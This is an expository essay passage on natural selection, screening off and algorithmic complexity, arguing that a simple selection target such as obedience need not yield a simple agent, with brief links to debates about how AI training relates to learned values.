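An invented example shows when selection distinguishes between mechanisms. Each pup receives one important order in its life. If it obeys, its chance of surviving to breed is 0.8, and if it disobeys, its chance is 0.5. Some pups have a *voice circuit*, which sends them towards any familiar voice. Others have a *matching circuit*, which checks the voice against their mother's smell. Each circuit produces obedience 90 per cent of the time, so the chance of survival with either one is:

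0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

A third circuit that produced obedience only half the time would give a survival rate of 0.65, so selection would favour both of the better circuits over it. But selection would not favour either of those two over the other. If one eventually replaced the other, that would be due to chance.

Suppose that the matching circuit takes more food to run, which lowers a pup's chance of survival by 2 percentage points whether or not it obeys. Pups with this circuit then survive 75 per cent of the time. If the two circuits start out equally common and offspring inherit their parents' circuit, the voice circuit's share will rise to about 50.7 per cent in one generation and to 90 per cent in 84 generations. The pups' level of obedience will not change during this time.

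In this case selection favours one mechanism over another for a reason unrelated to obedience. This is a problem for the claim that selection changes mechanisms only according to their effects on behaviour. Alexander's position still holds if it covers all of a mechanism's effects on the body, including how much food it uses, because the explanation still depends on what the mechanism does.

Whether the circuits tie also depends on where the pups live. In a valley full of impostors, the voice circuit might produce obedience to the mother only 60 per cent of the time, which would reduce survival to 0.68. If the matching circuit still produced obedience 90 per cent of the time, survival would be 0.75, even though running it lowers survival somewhat, and the circuit would spread. Two circuits with the same obedience rate can also lead to different survival rates. If one failed only when the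 mother gave a trivial order and the other failed when a hawk was overhead, an observer might record 90 per cent obedience for both, but the pups would not survive equally often.

### Screening off

The philosopher Robert Brandon used probability to say more exactly what selection acts on directly. Brandon (1982), in *The Levels of Selection*, argued that debates about the "units" of selection contain a separate question about the level at which it acts. To answer that question he used screening off, a relation that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had described in 1971. *A* screens off *B* from *C* when:

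P(*C* | *A* and *B*) = P(*C* | *A*) ≠ P(*C* | *B*)

Here P(*C* | *A*) is the probability of *C* given *A*. For example, low air pressure makes a barometer fall and makes a storm more likely. Someone who knows the pressure learns nothing more about the chance of a storm from the barometer. But someone who knows only the barometer reading would still learn something from the pressure, since the barometer might be broken.

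Brandon applies the idea mainly to organisms, arguing that phenotype screens off *genotype*, an organism's genetic make-up, from reproductive success. Two pups with the same bodies and habits in the same surroundings have the same prospects even if their genes differ. A broken leg, however, can give one pup different prospects from another with the same genes. Brandon took this to show that selection among organisms acts directly on phenotypes and only indirectly on genotypes. He also inferred that biologists should explain differences in reproductive success by differences in phenotype, and defended this view in *Discussion: Reply to Hitchcock* (1997).

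This doesn't decide between Alexander's view and that of Cosmides and Tooby, because a pup's neural circuits are as much a part of its phenotype as its behaviour is. But the same formula can be used to compare the behaviour with the circuit. Let *A* be obeying the order, *B* having the voice circuit and *C* surviving. If running either circuit doesn't itself reduce survival, a pup that obeys has a 0.8 chance of surviving whichever circuit it has. Among all pups with the voice circuit, whether or not they obey, the chance is 0.77. Obedience therefore screens off the circuit from survival, which is a precise version of Alexander's claim.

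When the matching circuit takes extra food to run, obedience no longer screens off the circuit from survival. An obedient pup has a 0.80 chance of survival with the voice circuit and 0.78 with the matching circuit. To restore the screening-off relation, *A* would have to include the pup's use of food as well as its obedience.

Something similar may happen in the wild. Biologists who studied *Gammarus minus*, a cave-dwelling crustacean, found evidence of selection for larger antennae and reduced eyes. They judged that the population's genetic structure did not support the view that phenotype screens off genotype in explaining differences in fitness. Screening off can fail when a gene has effects beyond the traits researchers have measured, just as running the matching circuit reduces fitness in a hidden way.

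In *Screening-Off and the Units of Selection* (1992), Sober challenged Brandon on whether screening off captures the idea that selection acts directly on phenotypes, whether it can characterise the problem of levels, and whether an event that screens off an earlier one is a better explanation than the earlier one. Brandon and several colleagues addressed each point in *Sober on Brandon on Screening-Off and the Levels of Selection* (1994). In *Discussion: Screening-off and Visibility to Selection* (1997), Hitchcock rejected Brandon's attempt to use screening off to reconstruct an argument by Mayr and Stephen Jay Gould that selection acts on organisms. Brandon replied that Hitchcock's two supposed counterexamples fail.

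We have good reason to doubt that screening off picks out a special level, because in an ordinary causal chain a later cause tends to screen off an earlier one. If you know the position of a car's throttle, also knowing the pressure on the pedal doesn't help you predict the speed of the engine. Phenotypes come later than genotypes in the chain that leads to reproduction, so we should expect them to screen genotypes off whether or not there is a special level at which selection acts.

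The same reasoning applies to obedience. Suppose a pup obeys an order to go inside and is in the burrow when the hawk arrives. If obedience mattered only by getting the pup there, then once we know it was in the burrow, we learn nothing more about its chances of survival from knowing that it obeyed. Being in the burrow therefore screens off obedience, just as obedience screened off the circuit. If the later cause were always the better explanation, we would have to stop explaining the pup's survival by its obedience. Screening off can show that one cause works entirely through another, but not which one a biologist should mention.

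### Modelling behaviour without its genetics

Biologists who study animal behaviour rarely know which genes affect it. In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen described the assumption that lets them work without this knowledge and named it the *phenotypic gambit*. They treat a behaviour as if the simplest possible genetic system controlled it. They assume that each strategy has its own gene variant, that offspring inherit their parents' strategy, and that mutations are common enough to give every strategy a chance to spread. They then work out which strategy would leave the most descendants, and bet that the real genetics would have led to much the same result.

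The gambit works well for the voice and matching circuits when running them does not itself lower a pup's survival. A model that includes only "obeys 90 per cent of the time" then correctly predicts how fast the two circuits together will replace a less obedient one, but not which of the two the pups will end up with. If running one of the circuits does lower survival, the model will also get the survival rates wrong unless the modeller knows about this effect.

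The gambit can fail because the most successful type does not breed true. Sickle-cell disease is the standard example. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, people with one copy do best, but on average half the children of two such parents have either two copies or none. Suppose one copy of a variant made a pup reliably obedient, two copies made it freeze at every sound, and having no copies made it ignore its mother. Selection could keep the variant in the population indefinitely without making all the pups obedient.

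Models of the best strategy can also fail when one gene affects several behaviours. If every mutation that made pups more willing to obey their mother also made them more willing to obey impostors, no variant would make pups obey only their mother, however well such pups would have done. These models also assume that selection has had time to work. If people cut down a forest and the mother's warnings now send her pups into the open, the pups will still behave according to the machinery they inherited, and a model of the best strategy for the new landscape will mispredict their behaviour. Cosmides and Tooby were most concerned with this last failure.

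### Fitness as a measure and as a target

Much of this argument reappeared in online discussions among people who study the risks of artificial intelligence. They often reasoned that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, but humans use contraception, so engineers who train a system for some goal should not expect it to pursue that goal. Kaj Sotala rejected the first step, arguing that evolution selects for particular traits and that fitness measures how strongly it selects for them.

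He illustrates this with the peppered moth. In England most of these moths were pale until pollution blackened some cities, where dark moths became better hidden from birds and became the more common kind. When the air became cleaner, pale moths became common again. "Selection for fitness" describes both periods, although selection favoured dark moths in the first and pale moths in the second.

Sotala also imagines a breeder with 100 moths who likes pale ones. Thirty-six have two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. She breeds all the moths with two copies, 36 of those with one and eight of those with none. If each moth she breeds contributes 100 eggs or sperm cells, each copy of the pale variant in the original group leaves an average of 45 copies, and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. The pale variant's share increases from 60 to 67.5 per cent.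 These averages are the fitnesses of the two variants, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness. She was choosing pale moths, and the fitnesses measure how strongly she favoured them.

One respondent answered that selection in nature doesn't favour traits at random. The breeder's choice of colour determines how fit pale moths are, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which colours help moths survive and reproduce, and moths evolve towards those colours. Another pointed out that animals that move between cold and warm climates have always been selected for "long fur if it's cold, short fur otherwise". One could in principle write fitness out as an enormous list of such conditions. The respondent thought that no animal follows the whole list because there are limits on how complex an animal can be, not because selection favours something different.

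A harsher critic asked why almost no men try to have hundreds of children by donating sperm, if humans still do what evolution selected them to do. Sotala replied that humans evolved without sperm banks, so selection could not have favoured donating to them.

Distinguishing success from its cause helps here, as it did with the balls in Sober's toy. In nature, success is reproducing, and paleness or obedience may cause it in one place and prevent it in another. Sotala is right that fitness is not a further trait alongside these, and his critics are also right that reproduction connects the changing list of traits. Such descriptions can complement each other, as Goode and Griffiths said of the frog. If the crocodiles disappeared, selection for obedience might stop or reverse, but reproducing would still count as success.

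### Why a variant spread and what is in the head

Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, described a human tendency as a "hardcoded override". Alex Turner, who argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can't directly specify responses to learned concepts, questioned the phrase. Arnold asked what could explain a strong, reliable human tendency to do X in situation Y, other than that evolution had selected for a drive to do it. Turner replied that this was not a mechanistic explanation. He argued that a modern genome specifies the brain and that evolution affects human values only through the genome, so once we take the genome as given, the remaining question is which solution evolution found. He added that evolution selects directly over genes, not over "high-level cognitive properties" such as a motivation to settle down at 23, though genetic mutations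 eventually affect such properties in the adult brain.

Turner and Alexander apply "directly" to opposite ends of the same process. A pup passes on its genes, so a change in how common they are is a direct record of selection. The pup's behaviour gets it away from the hawk, so behaviour is closer to the event that determines whether it survives. A motive can be far removed from the genes and still be a property that was selected for, in Sober's sense.

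Turner's stronger point is that a reliable tendency doesn't reveal its mechanism. GPT-3, an early large language model, was bad at checking parity (whether a count is odd or even), but nobody concludes that its designers built in special machinery for this. The comparison doesn't quite match Arnold's case, because nobody trained GPT-3 to fail at parity, whereas Arnold was proposing that there had been selection for the tendency. A history of selection makes it more likely that something heritable promotes the tendency, but doesn't show that it is a dedicated circuit. Arnold granted that he had not thought much about the possible mechanisms and said he had meant something less specific by "hardcoded".

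Quintin Pope developed the point about screening off. He argued that evolution shaped humans' learning processes and the brain circuits that provide reward, and that people then acquire their values by learning. If we know a person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings, then the evolutionary history behind them tells us nothing more about the person's values. Someone could easily mistake this for a denial of Brandon's claim, or for support of it, because both use the same term. But the two claims concern different outcomes:

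| | Brandon | Pope |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome to explain | How well an organism reproduces | What a person values |
| What we already know | The organism's phenotype | The person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings |
| What then adds nothing | The organism's genotype | The history of selection |

Both can be true of the same pup. Suppose an engineer built an exact copy of a newborn pup and raised it in an ordinary burrow. Although the copy would have no ancestors, it would still grow up to respond to the mother's call, and to an impostor's, just as the original would. One would predict its behaviour by examining its brain and upbringing, as Pope recommends. But this examination could not explain why wild pups with the same brain outnumber pups with different ones. That depends on how often pups of each kind lived to breed, which in turn depended on the hawks, impostors and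 other dangers the wild pups' ancestors faced.

A cause can matter a great deal even when something else screens it off. Evolution, for example, has a large influence on values, but it acts through reward circuitry. One reader asked Pope about a snake with human-level intelligence raised in human society, and suggested that its different evolutionary origins would make all the difference to its values. Pope agreed that the snake would probably come to value very different things, because it would lack humanlike reward circuitry.

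Pope was mainly interested in evidence about how an AI's values would relate to its training. He gave roughly 60 per cent of the weight to how people learn their values, 4 per cent to human evolution and the rest to other sources, though he later shifted much of this weight towards results from machine learning. Screening off supports a low figure for evolution only to the extent that we already know what does the screening, and nobody has a complete description of a human's learning process or a pup's. A biologist who can't read a pup's circuits still has reason to expect it to check a caller's smell before coming out if she knows that impostors have called at its ancestors' burrows for a thousand generations.

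## Why an outcome can be simple to state and complex to build

"Do what your parents say" has 24 characters, including spaces. Computers usually store an English character in eight bits (a bit is a 0 or a 1), so the sentence takes up 192 bits. Suppose an engineer wants to build a mechanical child that meets this specification. Typing in the sentence might be nearly enough if she starts with a machine that already understands English, but it gives her almost no help if she starts with motors, a camera, a microphone and an empty memory.

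### What the sentence leaves out

The machine has to recognise its parents, even when its mother has a new haircut, is in the dark or is on the telephone. The engineer also has to decide whether a stepfather or a recording of the mother's voice counts as a parent.

To obey its parents, a child has to recognize which of their words are orders. A father who reads a story aloud and comes to "Open the door!" hasn't told anyone to open a door. "It's cold in here" may be a request to shut the window, and "Go on, hit your brother again" is usually a warning not to. Orders also last for different lengths of time. "Put your coat on" stops applying when the family gets home, while "Don't talk to strangers" applies for years.

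Orders can conflict. The mother says bedtime is at eight, and the father says to stay up until Grandmother arrives. The engineer could make the latest order override earlier ones, but then a careless remark might cancel a standing rule about the stove. If the parents say never to open the front door, and a week later say to let an uncle in, they have made an exception and the old rule still stands.

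A machine that understood its orders perfectly would still have to carry them out. To obey "Tidy your room", it would have to know which things belong where, plan a route around the bed and pick up a sock. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought such tasks look easy to us only because the sensory and motor parts of the human brain have a billion years of evolution behind them. Moravec called abstract thought a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

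One short sentence is enough to tell a six-year-old to obey her parents, because she already knows who they are, what an order is and how to pick up a sock. The sentence only has to specify which of her abilities to use. Similarly, you can ask a pianist for the "Moonlight Sonata" in two words, though the score runs to many pages and learning to play it takes years.

### Description length

Mathematicians have a way to measure how much a short instruction takes for granted. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, credits three people who arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Ray Solomonoff was studying induction, Andrei Kolmogorov information and Gregory Chaitin randomness. The description length of a string *x* in a programming language *L* is the length in bits of the shortest program in *L* that prints *x*:

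K<sub>L</sub>(*x*) = min { length of *p* : running *p* in *L* prints *x* }

A string of a million zeros has a short description, because a short program can print 0 a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. There are fewer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> programs shorter than *k* bits, and when *k* is well below a million, that is far too few to cover all the possible records. To apply the measure to a mechanism, we must first write its blueprint as a string, such as a list of every neuron and its connections.

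Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff also explain Kolmogorov's conditional version in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (2004). K(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y* as an input. Let *x* be the blueprint of an obedient child and *y* the blueprint of the same child before anyone has told her to obey. K(*x* | *y*) may be little more than the 192 bits of the sentence, whereas K(*x*) also has to cover her eyesight, her grasp of English and the rest of her. Roughly, K(*x*) is at most K(*y*) + K(*x* | *y*), and nearly all of that total can come from K(*y*).

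The same difference matters in a debate about machines that are supposed to act well. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky (2016) defines the term as the claim that an AI's preferences would need to contain a large amount of data for the AI to do right without looking at humans any further. That condition rules out learning from people after the AI is finished. It doesn't hold for an obedient child, who can keep listening to her parents. She needs to understand their wishes when they state them, but she doesn't need to know them in advance.

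### Why the choice of language matters

Description length depends on the language. The *invariance theorem* limits how much. If *U* and *V* are two universal languages, meaning that each can express any computation, there is a constant *c* such that for every string *x*:

| K<sub>U</sub>(*x*) − K<sub>V</sub>(*x*) | ≤ *c*

The proof relies on interpreters. You can turn a short program in *V* into a program in *U* by putting an interpreter for *V*, written in *U*, in front of it. The interpreter adds the same number of bits whatever *x* is. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff report that Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, and that he concluded the complexity of *War and Peace*, which takes millions of bits, was as good as uniquely defined.

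But a few hundred bits is more than the whole of "Do what your parents say" takes up. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that no machine is the objective default for measuring a string's complexity. According to *LT^2C^2* (2013), the choice of machine becomes a fundamental problem for short sequences, since any sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. An engineer could design a language in which the symbol "A" prints the complete blueprint of an obedient child. The child would be about as simple as possible in that language, but only because the interpreter already contains the blueprint.

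English spoken to a six-year-old is a bit like this language, with the six-year-old as the interpreter. To translate the sentence into instructions for bare motors and sensors, you would have to add a description of someone who understands English. The invariance theorem still holds, but its constant now has to cover that description, which is most of what the engineer wanted to know. So the sentence's shortness is no evidence that an obedient creature is simple.

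It is also hard to show that a creature is complex in this sense. No program can compute the length of the shortest description of every string. As *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) explains, researchers usually estimate it by compressing the string, which gives only an upper bound. We can show that a pup's brain is simple by finding a short description of it, but if we don't find one, one may still exist.

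### Finding a mechanism by searching for it

The engineer can describe an intricate mechanism briefly without understanding it. Suppose she has a program *T* that reads any blueprint and, after a finite time, prints "yes" if the mechanism passes her test of obedience and "no" if it doesn't. She could write a second program that goes through all possible blueprints from shortest to longest, runs *T* on each and prints the first one that passes. This second program is only a few lines longer than *T*, and it will find a mechanism that passes if one exists. So the mechanism it finds has a description length no greater than the length of *T* plus a constant, however complicated the mechanism looks.

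In an online discussion of goals and complexity, one participant claimed that simple problems have no complex solutions, because a statement of the problem also specifies its solution. Another replied that "find a root of sin(*x*)" is simple but has many complex solutions. Every integer multiple of π is a root, so multiplying π by a random thousand-digit integer gives a root with a very long description. The first participant then made the weaker claim that no simple problem has *only* complex solutions. This is true of sin(*x*), since zero is also a root, and it holds for any simple problem as long as a program can check the solutions and at least one exists.

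The argument proves less about obedience than it may seem to. *T* has to check whether a mechanism obeys its parents, so it must specify who the parents are, what counts as an order and which order takes priority, which makes it much longer than 192 bits. *T* also has to finish running, so it can test the mechanism in a fixed set of situations but not on every order it could ever receive. A breeder or a natural environment doesn't go through blueprints in order of length, so the mechanism that survives may be much longer than the first one on the list.

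The search would also take far too long, because there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> strings exactly 300 bits long, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Zador includes a similar example in his list of short rules for wiring a network: "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", given the rules of the game. Following that rule still requires finding the network.

### Running time and working parts

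The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that takes this work into account. He explains in *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) that the *logical depth* of an object is the amount of computation needed to produce it from a near-minimal description. If an object's shortest program is its most plausible explanation, he reasons, then the program's running time tells us something about how long a history the object must have had. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) states the definition with an allowance of *c* bits:

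depth<sub>c</sub>(*x*) = min { running time of *p* : *p* prints *x*, and length of *p* ≤ K(*x*) + *c* }

Suppose the shortest program for a string has 1,000 bits and runs for a century, while another has 1,001 bits and finishes in a second. Without the allowance, the string would count as deep because of a one-bit difference, which would be odd. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts that Bennett first considered using only the running time of the shortest program and found that this measure was unstable in this way.

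Depth and description length can rank objects in opposite orders. The first million digits of π have a short description but take a fair amount of calculation to produce, while a million coin tosses have a very long description but can be printed at once by a program that contains them. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) notes that description length puts random and highly organised objects on the same level, whereas logical depth is low for both random and trivial objects.

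Neither measure counts working parts, meaning pieces that do different jobs, such as one that recognises the mother's voice and another that settles conflicts between orders. The table compares both measures and the number of working parts for some imaginary networks of neurons.

| Network | Description length | Logical depth | Working parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours | Short | Low | One kind, repeated |
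| A coin toss decides each connection | Very long | Low | None that do distinct jobs |
| The first on the engineer's list to pass her test | At most slightly longer than the test | High, unless a quicker short description exists | Possibly many |

People who call an agent complex usually mean that it has many working parts, each with its own conditions. The biologist at the outset had this in mind when she predicted an intricate animal that obeys only in circumstances like its ancestors'. She wants a description she can use to predict what the pup will do tomorrow, so a program that would take longer than the age of the universe to run doesn't help her. The length of the shortest program that produces the blueprint within a fixed time limit is a closer formal measure of the complexity she means.

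Even that measure would count the coin-toss network as extremely complex. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* discusses another measure, *sophistication*, which avoids this by splitting a description into two parts. The first part states the regularities and the second picks out the particular object. Sophistication is roughly the length of the first part. A biologist could explain how a pup recognises its mother without describing the many accidents in the pup's brain, such as which surplus cells happened to die.

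### Complex values and complex outcomes

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and ethics, distinguished how complex an agent is from how complex its effects are. He agreed that human values don't reduce to a few simple rules, but thought people too readily assumed that an agent with complex values must bring about a complex future.

Dai's example is an alien with all the values of a typical human and one more, a desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", an imaginary material that experiences only pleasure. The alien cares about this far more than about anything else, but as long as it can't do it, it behaves much like a person. If it hands its values to a superintelligent AI, the universe becomes very simple, although the alien's values are at least as complex as ours. Dai suspected that something similar might be true of us. Many human desires are easy to satisfy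 with a galaxy's resources, and the few that aren't could determine most of what happens. He assumed that the satisfaction of different values adds up. If one value multiplied the worth of another, leaving it out could spoil the result.

Dai also noted that simple values don't have to produce simple outcomes, and a reader thought that assuming they do was the more common mistake. The reader gave two examples of variety that takes many steps to produce. The goal of winning at Go leads to intricate play. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many neighbours they have, a pattern called the "r-pentomino" starts with five live cells and keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The final pattern is still simple by description length, because the five cells, the rules and the number of steps are enough to specify it.

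A boy might love drawing, climbing and his dog, but put his parents' orders ahead of them all. If they tell him to sit on a chair, he sits there all afternoon. Another boy might want only to obey, but have an architect for a mother, who tells him to build a model cathedral. Anyone who judged the boys' minds by what they did that afternoon would wrongly conclude that the first boy's was simpler.

### How much a genome can hold

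Biologists can roughly compare the inherited instructions for a brain with the brain itself. Zador puts the human genome at about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four different letters, so each nucleotide carries at most two bits and the whole genome at most about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or less than a gigabyte.

Zador assumes the brain has 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with about 1,000 connections each. Naming one neuron out of 10<sup>11</sup> takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37, bits. Listing the target of each of the 10<sup>14</sup> connections therefore takes about 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Recording the strengths of the connections would take more bits.

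Other estimates of the gap differ, but all are large. *Lost in translation* uses the same 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits for the genome but allows only one bit per synapse, for a total of about 10<sup>14</sup> bits, still some 17,000 times what the genome can hold. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, consider only the cortex and find a gap of five to six orders of magnitude. They also show that the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has no such gap. Its genome can hold about 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits, and a table of the connections between its 302 neurons needs only about 90,000.

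These figures measure different things. The genome figure is the most information the genome can hold, and selection may have filled much less of it, because selection can add only a limited amount of information each generation. The brain figure is the length of an explicit list of connections, and the shortest description may be far shorter. If the genes and the chemistry of the egg fully determined how a brain grew, the brain's shortest description could not be much longer than theirs. A gap between the figures can therefore mean that the wiring is highly regular, that chance and experience supplied the remaining information, or both.

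*Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone. The sizes alone don't show this, because a rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce identical grids in a billion brains. Researchers have to compare people's brains to find out how much their wiring differs.

Zador calls the limit on what one generation can pass to the next through its genes the *genomic bottleneck*, and argues that the genome carries rules for wiring a brain rather than behaviours or representations. Such rules can produce elaborate results, such as the burrows of deer mice, without any part of the genome containing a plan of the burrow. Closely related species of deer mice dig tunnels that differ greatly in length and complexity, and mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig as their biological parents do.

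He also suspects that the bottleneck is useful, because rules that have to be short are more likely to work in new situations. Visual and auditory cortex, for example, have quite similar wiring. He adds that genomes could be larger, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. This evidence is only suggestive, because it shows that an animal can carry that much DNA, but not that a human would gain or lose anything by using it to wire a brain.

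### Networks grown from small genomes

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small set of instructions can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. They used a small artificial neural network, the *g-network* (for genome), to generate the connections of a larger one, the *p-network* (for phenotype), which does the task. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, which the researchers liken to a set of molecules on a cell's surface. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them.

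The researchers train the p-network on its task for a short while, then train the g-network to reproduce the resulting connections. The g-network then generates a new p-network to start the next round. They ran 500 rounds for the task of recognising handwritten digits. The scores below are for images that the networks had not seen in training.

| Task | Parameters in p-network | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct when fully trained without compression |
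|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | About 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent in each case. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, performance fell to chance, so the g-network had captured which neurons should connect and not just a suitable spread of connection strengths. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed 492-fold played almost as well before training as a trained one, and compression could reach about 3,500-fold without much loss of performance.

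They also trained a simulated cheetah to run as fast as possible. Without compression, it often learned to tumble on its head or glide on its back. With a network compressed 4.9-fold, it ran normally from the first attempt. The bottleneck thus affected which way of moving fast the training produced, as well as how long its description was.

Compression didn't always give the network a useful start on a new task. A g-network trained on digits gave no advantage in recognising pictures of clothes and slightly slowed learning. A g-network trained on photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the original connections would have, with 92 times fewer parameters.

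These results show that a short genome can specify a competent network, but they don't explain how an actual genome specifies a brain. Shuvaev and colleagues say that their g-network isn't a realistic model of development. They also let what the p-network learned change its genome, whereas what a pup learns doesn't change its genes. They measured size in parameters, which is only a proxy for bits. And artificial networks often have more connections than they need, since engineers can frequently delete 90 per cent of them with little loss of accuracy.

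Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) asked how much the genome has to grow as the task gets harder in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. Their network reads a stream of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s among the last *n* digits is odd or even, for every *n* from 2 up to some maximum *N*. They added a copy of the same module each time *N* increased. When they trained the connections between modules directly, the number of parameters grew in proportion to *N* and to the square of the module's size. When a small g-network with three layers of 16 units generated those connections, the number of parameters stayed nearly constant as *N* grew.

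With 80 neurons per module and an *N* of 40, the g-network has to supply 38 sets of 6,400 connections, or 243,200 in all. It can do this because the connections it generates are very similar from one module to the next. The directly trained networks learned to solve the same tasks, but their connections were uncorrelated between modules. Two kinds of network therefore met the same specification, one with a short description and one whose connections showed no such pattern.

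### Inborn rewards and learned desires

A brain also changes after birth. An article in Asterisk magazine describes how Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two systems. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains mostly fixed rules that produce reflexes and rewards. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world.

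As Turner argued of genes, the fixed rules can't refer directly to learned concepts such as "Mum" or "bedtime". Byrnes proposes that other circuits get round this by learning to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. If a baby has an inborn dislike of angry voices, one of these circuits could learn which thoughts tend to come before an angry voice. By the age of six, the thought of touching the stove might make the child uneasy even when she is alone in the kitchen. An inborn rule about a sound would then have led to a learned aversion to disobeying.

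In an online comment, Byrnes guessed that the inborn reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) to write out, while everything an adult likes or wants might take millions or billions. He pointed out that humans have only about 25,000 genes but around 100 trillion synapses. His own likes include a brand of chocolate, the Charles River and a neighbour called Dani, and thousands of such likes clearly don't each have their own gene. He still called the inborn part intricate in its own way.

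These numbers are guesses, and Asterisk says that the details of the theory are far from validated. But it cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that much of the brain's evolved detail is in the steering subsystem, though the number of cell types doesn't give us the number of lines.

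The estimate for adults also depends on what the description can assume. A program that received a complete record of someone's upbringing might reconstruct her desires from fairly short inborn rules. Without the record, the program would have to contain everything she had picked up since birth. A newborn is capable of acquiring all this but has not yet done so. Bennett makes a similar distinction, in an essay on measures of complexity, between a system that is capable of complex behaviour and one in which it has occurred. Two girls could be born with the same dislike of angry voices. If one grows up with parents who only ever say "stop" and the other with parents who have a rule for every room in the house, the second will need a much longer description by the time she leaves home.

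## What the selector's target tells us about the agent's complexity

A simple selection target naturally suggests a simple agent. "Do what your parents say" is a simple requirement, so if selection favoured obedience, it should have produced an animal that simply obeys. You could then predict its behaviour in new circumstances from its parents' orders alone, without studying its other motives or the conditions in which its ancestors lived.

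Something like this does hold for certain physical problems. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that many of the problems natural structures must solve come from general facts of physics and engineering, which short equations can describe, so the best solutions tend to be simple too. A soap bubble, for example, forms a sphere because that shape has the least surface for the air inside it. But this argument requires a short description of the whole problem, and "Do what your parents say" is short only for a listener who already knows what parents and orders are. The argument also concerns the best possible solutions, whereas a variant can spread by doing slightly better than its rivals.

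### From outcomes to mechanisms

The case against the inference goes roughly as follows:

1. A selector responds only to outcomes, such as whether a pup did as its mother ordered and lived to breed.
2. Many different mechanisms produce outcomes that score equally well.
3. Which of these mechanisms arises and spreads depends on the parts the animal already has, on what each mechanism costs to run, and on chance.
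4. So the simplicity of the target doesn't carry over to the agent.

The outcomes that natural selection acts on include how much food a mechanism uses, as with the voice and matching circuits. Selection therefore favours mechanisms that need little food, but these don't always have short descriptions. A million neurons in a regular grid take few words to describe and a lot of food to keep alive, while a tangle of fifty neurons may need a longer description and almost no food. An engineer can also read a program before deciding whether to keep it. But if she gives shorter programs a higher score, simplicity is part of her target, and she no longer needs to infer it.

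Computer models of gene networks, in which genes switch one another on and off, give some idea of how many mechanisms can score alike. *Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype* (2020) considered a set of about 10<sup>145</sup> possible networks. Only about one in 10<sup>16</sup> had a fitness of 0.99 or more, but that is still some 10<sup>129</sup> networks. Simple behaviour doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism either. *Models, networks and algorithmic complexity* (2016) points out that a network can classify very well, and in effect implement a simple model, while containing a lot of inefficient or irrelevant code.

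An animal's existing traits affect which mechanism evolves. In a species whose young already follow their mother by smell, a mutation might produce obedience by making her call strengthen the urge to follow. In a species whose young already flee indoors from loud noises, it might do so by making her call frightening. Both kinds of pup come in when their mother calls, but those that come out of fear ignore a quiet call, and those that follow her scent get lost when rain has washed it away. Once one mechanism is common, a mutant with the other has no advantage unless its mechanism uses fewer resources or fails less often, so the species' mechanism can depend on which mutation happened to occur first.

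These premises support the conclusion that we can't infer a simple agent from a simple target, but they don't show that the agent will be complex. Even if ten thousand mechanisms could pass a test, a simple one might nearly always arise first.

### One criterion, many desires

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* uses humans as an example of a simple criterion producing a complicated agent. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet people want tasty food, sex, status, music and friends, and have no instinctive horror of condoms.

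He grants that an animal concerned only with its genes is possible in principle. It wouldn't need a separate drive to eat, because knowing that starving animals don't reproduce would be enough to make it eat. But it would need to know a great deal. Humans have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, and biologists worked out many of the causes of reproductive success only in the last hundred years. Without that knowledge, an ancestor trying to maximise its fitness would have done badly.

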